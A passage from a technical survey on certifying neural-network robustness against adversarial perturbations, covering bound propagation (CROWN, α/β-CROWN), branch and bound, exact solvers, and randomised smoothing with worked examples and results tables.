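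Reducing the number of hidden units is better than shrinking the images, because CLEVER's difficulty in finding steep regions depends on the number of input coordinates, and a test on tiny images would hide it. The smaller network should also be fully trained, because estimation errors can grow during training.

If the score is too high on the smaller network, the analyst has good reason to distrust the method on the larger one. Even if the score is accurate on the smaller network, the larger one may still have steep regions that the smaller one lacks. If a useful proven bound is available for the larger network itself, it should replace the score in any claim that an input is safe.

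## Proving a bound by propagation and case splitting

A CLEVER score can be too high because the samples may miss the steepest slope. A proof has to cover every point in the region, so verifiers compute with ranges of values instead of individual inputs. They start from the limits on the perturbed input, derive each layer's limits from those of the layer before, and end with a lower bound on the margin. The computed ranges are usually wider than the ranges the network can produce, so the certified radius is usually smaller than the true one and never exceeds it.

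The two-unit network from earlier sections shows how loose the bounds from different methods are. Its margin is g(x) = 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the input is (0.5, 0), and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε. The minimum adversarial distortion is 1.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, stores a lower and an upper bound for every unit. It computes the upper bound of a weighted sum from the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so applying the ReLU to both ends of an input interval gives the output interval.

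1. The inputs lie in 0.5 − ε ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5 + ε and −ε ≤ x₂ ≤ ε.
2. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between 0.5 − 2ε and 0.5 + 2ε.
3. Each ReLU therefore outputs at most 0.5 + 2ε.
4. The margin is at least 3 − 2(0.5 + 2ε) = 2 − 4ε.

This lower limit reaches zero at ε = 0.5, so intervals certify a radius of 0.5, the same radius that the product of the layer norms gives. The first sum is highest when x₂ = ε and the second when x₂ = −ε. An interval does not record which input produced its end point, so step 4 combines two values that cannot occur together. In a deep network, this loss of information recurs at every layer.

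Intervals use some information that layer norms leave out. At the input (−1, 0), both units are inactive and stay inactive until ε exceeds 0.5. The true distance is 2, and intervals certify a radius of 1.25, while the layer norms certify only 3/4 = 0.75.

### Linear bounds

A tighter method keeps a formula for each unit instead of two numbers, so that opposing effects of the same input can cancel. The obstacle is the ReLU, which is not linear. Let z be the value entering a ReLU, with known limits l ≤ z ≤ u. If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly z, and if u ≤ 0, it is exactly 0. If l < 0 < u, the sign of z is uncertain and the unit is called unstable. Two straight lines then enclose the output:

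αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is free.

A backward pass turns these lines into a bound on the margin. It starts from the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where the weight is positive, it replaces the ReLU with its lower line, and where the weight is negative, with its upper line, so each replacement can only reduce the total. It then writes every z in terms of the previous layer's outputs, adds up the coefficients, and repeats the process until only the inputs remain. The result has the form g(x) ≥ a·x + c. By Hölder's inequality, the lowest value of the right-hand side within ℓp distance ε of x₀ is

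a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the small network at ε = 0.75, both sums lie between −1 and 2, so the upper line is (2/3)(z + 1). Both ReLUs have negative weights, which gives

g(x) ≥ 3 − (2/3)(x₁ + x₂ + 1) − (2/3)(x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 5/3 − (4/3)x₁.

The two x₂ terms cancel. The highest possible x₁ is 1.25, where the bound is zero. For any ε above 0.25, the same calculation gives a lowest margin of 2.25 − 3ε, so linear bounds certify a radius of 0.75. At that radius, intervals give a lowest margin of −1, while the true value is 0.5. The remaining error comes from the upper lines. At the point (1.25, 0), each ReLU outputs 1.25, but its upper line is at 1.5.

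In deeper networks, a verifier needs the limits l and u for every hidden unit before it can start the final pass. It computes them one layer at a time by running the same backward pass with each hidden unit in place of the margin. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) gives the total running time as O(m²n³) for m layers of n units each. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the running time by about eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four.

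### From a yes-or-no answer to a radius

The backward pass tests one fixed ε. The lines depend on l and u, which change with ε, so a deep network has no simple formula for the largest radius that the method can certify. Bisection finds it numerically. The program keeps the largest radius it has certified and the smallest at which the proof failed, tests their midpoint, and replaces the first with the midpoint if the proof succeeds or the second if it fails.

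On the small network, linear bounds succeed at 0.7, where the lowest margin is 0.15, and fail at 0.8, where it is −0.15. The next test is at 0.75, the exact limit of the method. Each step halves the remaining interval. Weng and colleagues allowed 15 steps, which narrow it by a factor of more than 30,000.

The search can safely stop early because every radius that passed has its own proof. As with Lipschitz constants, bounding each margin directly gives a tighter bound than bounding the two logits separately, so the program subtracts one class's output weights from the other's before the backward pass.

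### How CLEVER's authors moved to proofs

Several of the researchers who developed CLEVER also published two alternatives that give proven bounds in 2018, the same year as CLEVER. Fast-Lin fixes the lower slope α of its linear bounds at u/(u − l), which makes the upper and lower lines parallel. The upper and lower bounds on an output then share the same input coefficients, so the program computes them only once. Weng and colleagues point out that Wong and Kolter had already derived the same layer-by-layer calculation from the dual of a linear programme.

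Fast-Lip keeps CLEVER's formula but replaces the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant L with a proven upper bound. It first finds which units can change sign within the region. For each entry of the gradient, it then chooses the states of those units that make the entry as large as possible. The norm of these maxima is the bound on L.

In the small network, both units can change sign once ε exceeds 0.25. The first gradient entry can then be as large as 2 in absolute value, and the second as large as 1. The ℓ1 norm of these bounds is 3, so Fast-Lip certifies 2/3, or about 0.67. The true L is 2, because the first entry reaches 2 only when both units are active and the second reaches 1 only when exactly one unit is active.

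Weng and colleagues also ran Fast-Lin on the two tiny MNIST networks for which they compared CLEVER scores with exact distances. The figures are for random targets in ℓ∞, and the times are averages per image on one processor core.

| Network | Fast-Lin radius | CLEVER score | Exact distance | Fast-Lin time | Time for the exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 20 units each | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 3 ms | 38 s |
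| Three layers, 20 units each | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 6 ms | 11.6 hours |

Fast-Lin's radius was between a third and two-fifths of the exact distance. Adding one small layer increased the exact solver's time about a thousandfold but only doubled Fast-Lin's.

The proven radii fell much faster than the CLEVER scores as networks got deeper. These are average ℓ∞ results for MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer, again with random targets:

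| Layers | Product of layer norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CLEVER | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.072 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.130 |

The CLEVER score was about twice the Fast-Lin radius for the two-layer networks and nearly ten times the radius for the four-layer ones. The attack distortions changed little, so most of the drop in the proven radii probably reflects looser bounds. No one computed the exact distances for these networks, so the table cannot show how many individual CLEVER scores were too high.

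No single method gave the best bound in every norm. In ℓ1, Fast-Lip certified a bound of 5.10 on the two-layer network, while Fast-Lin certified 3.88. In ℓ2, with the least likely class as the target, even the product of layer norms gave a larger bound than Fast-Lin on the four-layer network (0.237 versus 0.207).

Fast-Lin took between 0.2 and 2.3 seconds per image on the networks in the table. A linear programming solver using the same hidden-layer limits certified radii about 10% larger on the two- and three-layer networks, but took 21 and 53 seconds. The solver was too slow for the four-layer network.

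CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced later that year, chooses the lower slope for each unit separately. It sets α = 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the ReLU and its lower line. Compared with Fast-Lin, this raised the average certified radius by 19% to 21%, depending on the norm, on the four-layer MNIST network and by 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, but roughly doubled the running time. On the four-layer network the ℓ∞ radius rose to 0.010, which is still about an eighth of the CLEVER score.

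CROWN also handles smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid. Where the curve bends downwards, a tangent lies above it and a chord between its end points lies below it. Where it bends upwards, the chord lies above it and the tangent below. If the range of z includes both kinds of curvature, CROWN uses tangents that pass through the end points of the range.

### Optimising the lines

CROWN chooses the slope α for each unit separately, but the best value depends on how the unit's output is used in the rest of the network. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for better values without risking a false proof. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) do this by gradient ascent in *Fast and Complete*, and later papers call their method α-CROWN.

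To see why α matters, suppose the margin adds the two ReLUs instead of subtracting them: h(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1. At (0.5, 0) with ε = 0.4, each ReLU's input lies between −0.3 and 1.3. Using the same α for both lower lines gives h(x) ≥ 2αx₁ − 0.1. Since x₁ is at least 0.1, the margin is at least 0.2α − 0.1. A slope of 0 gives a bound of −0.1, which is too low to prove robustness. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.81 gives 0.06, and the best slope, 1, gives 0.1.

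In a deep network, α-CROWN also tightens the hidden units' limits, because those limits depend on the slopes in earlier layers. A smaller range for z brings the two lines closer together. Xu and colleagues found that this can produce a better bound than a linear programme that keeps its original limits for the hidden units. Such a programme can use both lower lines, 0 and z, at once, which enclose the ReLU in a triangle with the upper line. But it has to keep l and u fixed, because changing them during the calculation would make the problem non-linear.

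Optimising α cannot remove all the error, because α-CROWN still encloses each neuron separately in a convex shape. Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that all such methods face a limit, which they called the convex relaxation barrier. The smallest convex shape for a ReLU is the triangle, so none of these methods can give a tighter bound than a linear programme that uses the triangle for every unit and computes every hidden limit in the same way. α-CROWN can still give a tighter bound than a linear programme with loose hidden limits.

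On the original small network, every method of this kind certifies at most 0.75 at (0.5, 0), however long it runs. The network's margin subtracts both ReLUs, so only the upper lines affect the bound. Those lines are already the top edges of the triangles, and the limits on both sums are exact, so neither the lines nor the limits can be tightened.

### Splitting into cases

A verifier can get past the barrier by considering the two possible signs of an unstable unit separately. In each case the unit is exactly linear, so it needs no enclosing lines. For the small network at ε = 1, x₁ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and x₂ between −1 and 1:

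| Active units | Margin | Lowest value over all permitted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 − 2x₁ | 0 |
| First only | 3 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| Second only | 3 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 |
| Neither | 3 | 3 |

The margin never falls below zero, so splitting certifies a radius of 1, the exact distance. Both splits are necessary because if the verifier splits only on the first unit, the case where that unit is active still has a lowest margin of 2.25 − 3ε, and the certified radius stays at 0.75.

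k unstable units can produce 2ᵏ cases, so verifiers avoid listing them all. Branch and bound starts with the whole region and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is negative, it picks an unstable unit, splits the region in two, and bounds each part. It discards every part whose margin is provably positive and keeps splitting the rest. It stops when no parts remain or it finds an adversarial example.

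The choice of which unit to split strongly affects the running time. One common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) computes the resulting bounds for that rule's most promising candidates before choosing one.

#### Keeping track of the signs

Branch and bound can be incomplete when it uses ordinary linear bounds. After a split, these bounds treat the unit as active or inactive but don't exclude the inputs for which this is false. Xu and colleagues prove that the search can then fail to decide a case even after splitting every unit.

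In the example above, the two units cannot both be inactive. Both sums would have to be negative, but they add up to 2x₁, and x₁ is at least 0.1. A verifier that misses this contradiction would get a margin of h = −0.1 for that case, which looks like a failure, and would have nothing left to split. Xu and colleagues use a linear programming solver to detect such contradictions, and call it only when the faster bounds stop improving or no unstable units remain.

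*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds the sign conditions into the backward pass instead. For each split, it adds a term with a multiplier β ≥ 0, which is −βz in the case z ≥ 0 and +βz in the case z < 0. Wherever the sign condition holds, the term is zero or negative, so adding it cannot raise the margin, and the result is still a valid lower bound. The method then uses gradient ascent to search for the values of β that make this bound as high as possible.

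In the impossible case, adding β(x₁ + x₂) and β(x₁ − x₂) changes the bound from −0.1 to 2βx₁ − 0.1, which is at least 0.2β − 0.1 and so increases without limit as β grows. No input's margin can exceed every such bound, so the case contains no inputs and the verifier can discard it.

The multipliers also improve bounds in cases that contain inputs. When only the first unit is active, h = x₁ + x₂ − 0.1, which has a minimum of −0.4 over the whole square. In this case x₁ − x₂ is negative, so adding β(x₁ − x₂) to h with β = 1 gives a lower bound on h of 2x₁ − 0.1, which is at least 0.1.

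Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN combined with branch and bound is sound and complete. With the best α and β and fixed limits on the hidden units, β-CROWN gives the same bound as a linear programme that includes the splits. Unlike the usual linear programming solvers, it runs efficiently on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once.

They tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 robustness questions each and a limit of one hour per question. The table gives the average time and the share of questions that reached the limit. The figures for the first two methods come from earlier publications, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap.

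| Method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming with BaBSR | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| α-CROWN with occasional linear programming | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 6 s (0%) |

On the base network, β-CROWN examined about 200 times as many cases as the linear programming method in a twentieth of the time. A somewhat weaker bound can therefore be the better choice inside a search if it is very fast to compute. The branching method also affected the running time. With BaBSR instead of FSB, β-CROWN took 226 seconds on the same network.

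#### Stopping before the search is complete

Branch and bound can also stop early and report the lowest bound among the remaining cases. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with three other methods by certified accuracy on adversarially trained networks. One of these, SDP-FO, uses semidefinite programming, a more expressive kind of optimisation in which the unknowns form a matrix. Another, PRIMA, encloses several ReLUs together, so the barrier for methods that enclose each neuron separately does not apply to it.

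| Method | MNIST, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | Time per image | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% | 0.1 s | 35.5% | 0.6 s |
| SDP-FO | 43.4% | over 20 h | 39.6% | over 25 h |
| PRIMA | 44.5% | 136 s | 41.5% | 5 s |
| β-CROWN, stopped early | 70.5% | 21 s | 44.0% | 6 s |
| Accuracy under PGD attack | 76.5% | – | 50.0% | – |

On MNIST, CROWN could prove robustness for almost none of the images, although the network was robust on at least 70% of them. On CIFAR-10, the simple bounds were much closer to the accuracy under attack, and case splitting improved them less.

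### Exact solvers

General-purpose solvers offer another route to completeness. As in LipMIP, a mixed-integer programme gives each unstable ReLU a variable s that must be 0 or 1. If z enters the unit and y leaves it, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

When s = 1, the constraints force y = z, and when s = 0, they force y = 0. The solver then minimises the margin subject to these constraints for all units, the network's weights and the limits on the input. If s may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints reduce to the upper line of the linear bounds, so linear relaxation is the mixed-integer problem without the requirement that s be a whole number.

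Solvers for such problems also use branch and bound, and how well these solvers work depends strongly on the hidden limits l and u. Tighter limits fix the state of more units in advance and shrink the triangles around the others. The methods can also be combined. On small fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues used 80% of the time budget to compute hidden limits by mixed-integer programming before splitting with β-CROWN.

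Reluplex, which provided the exact distances in the comparison with Fast-Lin, uses satisfiability modulo theories, a technique that combines a search over logical alternatives with a solver for arithmetic constraints. It starts with the linear constraints and special rules for the ReLUs. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when needed, and each split creates two linear programmes. A related tool, Planet, uses a satisfiability solver to choose which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. Such a solver searches for true-or-false assignments that meet a set of conditions.

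Both tools guarantee an exact answer given enough time, but the problem is NP-complete and can take prohibitively long to solve. Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex could take a few hours to check a single example on a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Reluplex also works mainly in ℓ∞, where the limits on the input are linear, because its constraints cannot express the curved boundary of an ℓ2 ball.

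A newer tool, NeuralSAT, adds conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in satisfiability solvers. When a combination of unit states leads to a contradiction, the solver records a rule that excludes that combination and often many similar ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description by NeuralSAT's developers, who say the tool needs no tuning for individual problems.

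### Reducing the number of splits

Newer methods try to prove more before splitting, for example by adding cutting planes. These are linear inequalities that hold for every actual input but exclude some of the impossible points that a relaxation allows. In the small network, the two ReLU outputs add up to at most 1 + 2ε. At ε = 0.75 this limit is 2.5, while the separate upper lines allow a total of 3. Adding the inequality gives a lowest margin of 2 − 2ε and certifies the exact radius of 1 without any splits.

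The useful inequality is easy to find by hand here, but in a large network the verifier has to search for such inequalities, and each one adds to the computation needed for a bound. The α,β-CROWN verifier, which combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN, includes two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. Another component, GenBaB, extends branch and bound to activations other than the ReLU.

In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify. As the team explains in its contribution to Kaulen and colleagues, this method removes parts of a region that it can already rule out and tightens the hidden units' limits. The small network at ε = 1 shows how that can help:

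1. Linear bounds give g(x) ≥ 1.125 − 1.25x₁. This can be negative only if x₁ is above 0.9, so the verifier discards everything else.
2. In the remaining region, both sums lie between −0.1 and 2.5, compared with −1.5 and 2.5 before. New linear bounds leave only the inputs with x₁ above 1.46.
3. There, both sums are always positive. The margin is exactly 3 − 2x₁, which is at least zero because x₁ cannot exceed 1.5.

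Two rounds of clipping thus prove the exact radius without splitting on either unit. Most real networks have far more unstable units and will still need splits, but each discarded part leaves less to search. The team reports that the method reduced the problem size and the total running time by more than half on networks that serve as Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system is stable. It gives no comparable figure for image classifiers.

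### Certified bounds on the local slope

All the methods since Fast-Lin bound the margin directly. The other way to repair CLEVER is to keep its formula but use a proven upper bound on L, as Fast-Lip does. Fast-Lip works poorly in deep networks because many units in later layers are unstable, and it chooses their worst states separately for each gradient entry.

Later methods track these dependencies better. *RecurJac* bounds the gradient recursively from layer to layer. A 2022 method by Shi and colleagues applies linear bounds and branch and bound to the gradient itself. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, this makes its bounds nearly as tight as those from exact mixed-integer programming, and the method can handle larger networks.

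For the ℓ2 norm, many methods build on LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming. The slope of a ReLU between any two points is between 0 and 1, and LipSDP combines these limits for all neurons into one large matrix inequality with an unknown number F. If F satisfies the inequality, L is at most √(1/F), so the solver maximizes F. The bound holds over the whole input space, and computing it becomes very slow for deep networks.

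*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* changes both. It breaks the large problem into a sequence of small ones, each of which passes a matrix to the next, so the computation grows only in proportion to the depth. It also computes the slope limits for each neuron within a chosen ℓ2 ball. A ReLU that is always active in that ball has a slope of exactly 1, and one that is always inactive has a slope of exactly 0. A faster variant replaces the small optimisation problems with explicit formulas, but its bounds are somewhat looser.

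As the ball shrinks, fewer units can change state, and the proven bound approaches the exact norm of the network's gradient at the centre. But the certified radius still cannot exceed the ball's radius R, so even an exact L for a ball of radius 1/256 can certify at most 1/256.

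## Certifying large models by adding random noise

Bound propagation and branch and bound work through a network layer by layer, so their bounds get looser and their running times longer as networks grow. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input, counts the predictions and calculates a certified radius from the counts. This made it the first method to certify classifiers on full-size ImageNet photographs. However, the certificate covers a modified classifier and has a small probability of being wrong.

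Lécuyer and colleagues gave the first guarantee of this kind, using mathematics from differential privacy. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then proved a guarantee with the largest radius possible given only the class probabilities.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Take any classifier f as the base model. Add independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often under this noise. If p_A is the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up, g returns the same class for every perturbation whose ℓ2 length is below

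R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when p_A = 0.9 and 1.16 when p_A = 0.99.

The two-class proof looks for the base model that would make the prediction easiest to change.

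1. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. All the analyst knows about f is that it returns class A with probability p_A when the noise is centred on x.
2. In the worst case, f returns A in exactly the places that become least likely after the move. These are the points that lie furthest back, against the direction of δ. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on hypothesis tests, the worst f is therefore a linear classifier. Its boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x.
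3. After the move, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂ ahead of the centre. Class A's probability is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, a perturbation of length 1 can reduce class A's probability to 63% at worst, so A is still the most likely class. A perturbation of length 1.2 could reduce it to 47%.

The proof makes no assumption about f, so f can have any architecture and any number of layers. If f is linear, R is the exact distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because for every longer perturbation some base model with the same probabilities changes its decision.

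The theorem also follows from the margin-over-slope formula behind CLEVER. Results published later in 2019 show that Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The difference between two classes' values therefore has a constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the difference by this constant gives R. Smoothing replaces CLEVER's estimate of L with a bound set by the choice of σ. The margin, which CLEVER computes exactly, must then be estimated, but this is much easier than estimating L.

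### The sampling procedure

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it from samples:

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for the class's probability with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for proportions. With an error probability of α = 0.001, the limit is above the true probability at most 0.1% of the time.
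4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

The fresh sample is necessary because the winning class's share of the vote is often higher than its true probability, and reusing the same count would bias the limit upwards. If step 1 picks the wrong class, the procedure usually abstains, and the guarantee still holds.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and all 100,000 copies receive the same class. The lower limit is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993, and the radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. If 99,000 copies agree, the limit is about 0.989 and the radius about 1.15.

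Step 4 treats all the remaining votes as if they went to a single rival class, which can waste information. If one class has a probability of 45% and no other exceeds 10%, the theorem supports a radius of 0.29, but the procedure abstains.

The largest radius that can be certified grows only slowly with the number of noisy copies. At σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of about 1.2 with 1,000 copies, 1.6 with 10,000, 1.9 with 100,000 and 2.2 with a million. The same limits apply even if the base model returns the same class for every input and the true distance is therefore infinite.

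Lowering the error probability α has a comparatively small effect on the radius. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius for a unanimous vote from 1.91 to 1.82. At α = 0.001, an analyst who certifies 10,000 images will issue at most ten false certificates on average. Repeating the procedure on the same image until it gives a large radius invalidates this guarantee, because each repeat is another chance of error.

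### Why sampling works here but not for CLEVER

CLEVER also draws random points around the input, but it uses them to estimate the maximum gradient norm over a region, while smoothing estimates a mean, the probability that the base model returns class A.

Suppose 100,000 draws all miss some part of the input space. With 99.9% confidence, that part has a probability of less than 0.00007, so the base model's behavior there can change the mean by less than 0.00007. The effect on a maximum has no such limit, because the function can be arbitrarily steep in an arbitrarily unlikely region. A confidence limit on the maximum therefore requires a further assumption about how the function behaves between the sampled points. A confidence limit on the mean requires only that the variable is bounded, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing in general terms as a way to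 certify expectations of bounded functions.

The invented network from the section on misleading scores changes its decision at a distance of 1.15, but CLEVER gave it a score of 5 because none of the sampled points fell in the steep part of the margin.

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.09 produces almost the same points as CLEVER's sampling did. The base model gives every copy the same class, and the procedure certifies 0.09 × 3.81, or about 0.34. From practically the same evidence, CLEVER overestimates the distance by a factor of four and smoothing underestimates it by a factor of three. With σ = 0.5, about 1% of the copies cross the boundary and the procedure certifies about 1.14, just below the true distance. (The decision boundary in this example is flat, so the smoothed classifier makes the same decisions as the base model.)

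The guarantee holds only if the confidence limit applies to the quantity in the theorem, and attempts to speed up smoothing can violate this condition. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy runs with draws from a distribution that approximates the network's behaviour under noise. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. Their confidence limit covers chance variation among those draws, but not the difference between the approximation and the network. A radius computed this way is a certificate only if something else bounds the approximation error.

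*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports a less obvious mismatch in AuditVotes, a variant that discards some of the noisy copies before counting the votes. The AuditVotes theorem uses each class's share of the copies that remain, while the proof uses its share of all copies. Suppose AuditVotes discards half the copies, and the rest split 90% to 10% between two classes. With σ = 0.5, the theorem's shares give a radius of 0.64, while the proof's give 0.38.

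### What the guarantee leaves out

The certificate covers only g, and f may be as easy to attack as before. To keep the protection, an operator has to add noise and take a vote for every prediction. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on one graphics card, but only 0.15 seconds to predict its class from 100 noisy copies. With 100 copies, the procedure abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000. An attacker's perturbation just inside the certified radius cannot change the class that g returns, but it can bring the vote so close to a tie that the sampled version of g abstains.

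Noise also makes images harder to classify. Sun, Mao and Vechev (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025) certified one pretrained system on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The table gives certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius, and the value at radius 0 is ordinary accuracy.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
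| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros appear because even a unanimous vote among 10,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of only about 3.2σ. Certifying anything at radius 2 requires enough noise to lower ordinary accuracy by nearly 40 points.

Sun and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. They prove that the theorem still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. A second smoothed network chooses σ, and its choice is certified to stay the same within a radius of its own. The final radius is the smaller of the two radii, and the two error probabilities add up. They also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

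After fine-tuning, this system certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 8.8% at 1.75. It beat an earlier method with variable noise at most radii, but the pretrained system with a fixed σ of 0.5 was more accurate at several radii up to 1.25. The advantage of variable noise is that it can certify some images at radius 1.75, where the fixed system certifies none.

The ℓ∞ certificates for large images are tiny because converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ divides it by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 protects against changes of about a third of one brightness step per pixel value, and even a radius of 3 covers about two steps.

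Higher resolution can make up for some of this, because an image with more pixels can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can have four times the σ with the same content still visible. The ℓ2 radius and √d both grow fourfold, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Changing the type of noise does not solve the problem, because Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base model requires the noise in almost every coordinate to grow in proportion to √d.

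### Removing the noise before classifying

An ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy images and often misclassifies them, so its votes certify only small radii. Cohen and colleagues trained their base models on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a second network in front of an existing classifier to remove the noise. The theorem still applies because the two networks together form a base model. For a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 4% to 31%, or to 33% when it was designed with full access to the classifier.

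Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, and they learn to do this from inputs of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where a smaller a means more noise. Setting (1 − a)/a = σ² matches the noise level to the smoothing noise. The program multiplies the noisy copy by √a, runs the diffusion model once and classifies the result.

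A single denoising step gave better accuracy here than multiple steps, although generating a picture from pure noise usually takes hundreds. The suggested explanation is that each further step adds a little new noise and destroys information about the original picture. A single step is also much faster, which matters because every certificate needs thousands of runs.

These are certified accuracies, in percent, at several ℓ2 radii. Each figure comes from the noise level that worked best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the accuracies in a row.

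| Method | ImageNet images tested | ImageNet 0.5 | ImageNet 1.0 | ImageNet 2.0 | CIFAR-10 0.5 | CIFAR-10 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 500 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 43 | 22 |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| Denoising and classifying in one network (2025) | 500 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 61.4 | 39.2 |
| Diffusion denoiser with adversarial noise in training (2025) | 100 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 62.8 | 46.6 |

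The 2022 ImageNet result required no new training, but the CIFAR-10 figures in the same table row include fine-tuning. The same method certifies 79.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25.

The last row is from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. A diffusion model misjudges some of the noise, so the cleaned image differs from the original. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that makes this difference most misleading and train the classifier on the resulting cleaned images. Their ImageNet figures are the highest in the table, but with only 100 test images, a result of 74% is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 82%. Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, which certified 68% of the same images at radius 0.5, is better evidence. On CIFAR-10, with 500 test images, their method is clearly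 ahead at radius 1.0 but not at 0.5.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to do both jobs. A standard-size version certified an ImageNet image in 6 seconds with 10,000 copies, while their rerun of the 2022 diffusion method took 3 minutes 52 seconds. They report higher certified accuracy than diffusion methods at every radius. However, their rerun used a smaller classifier and reached 61.0% at radius 0.5, ten points below the 2022 method's original result. That original result is also higher than the new network's accuracy at that radius.

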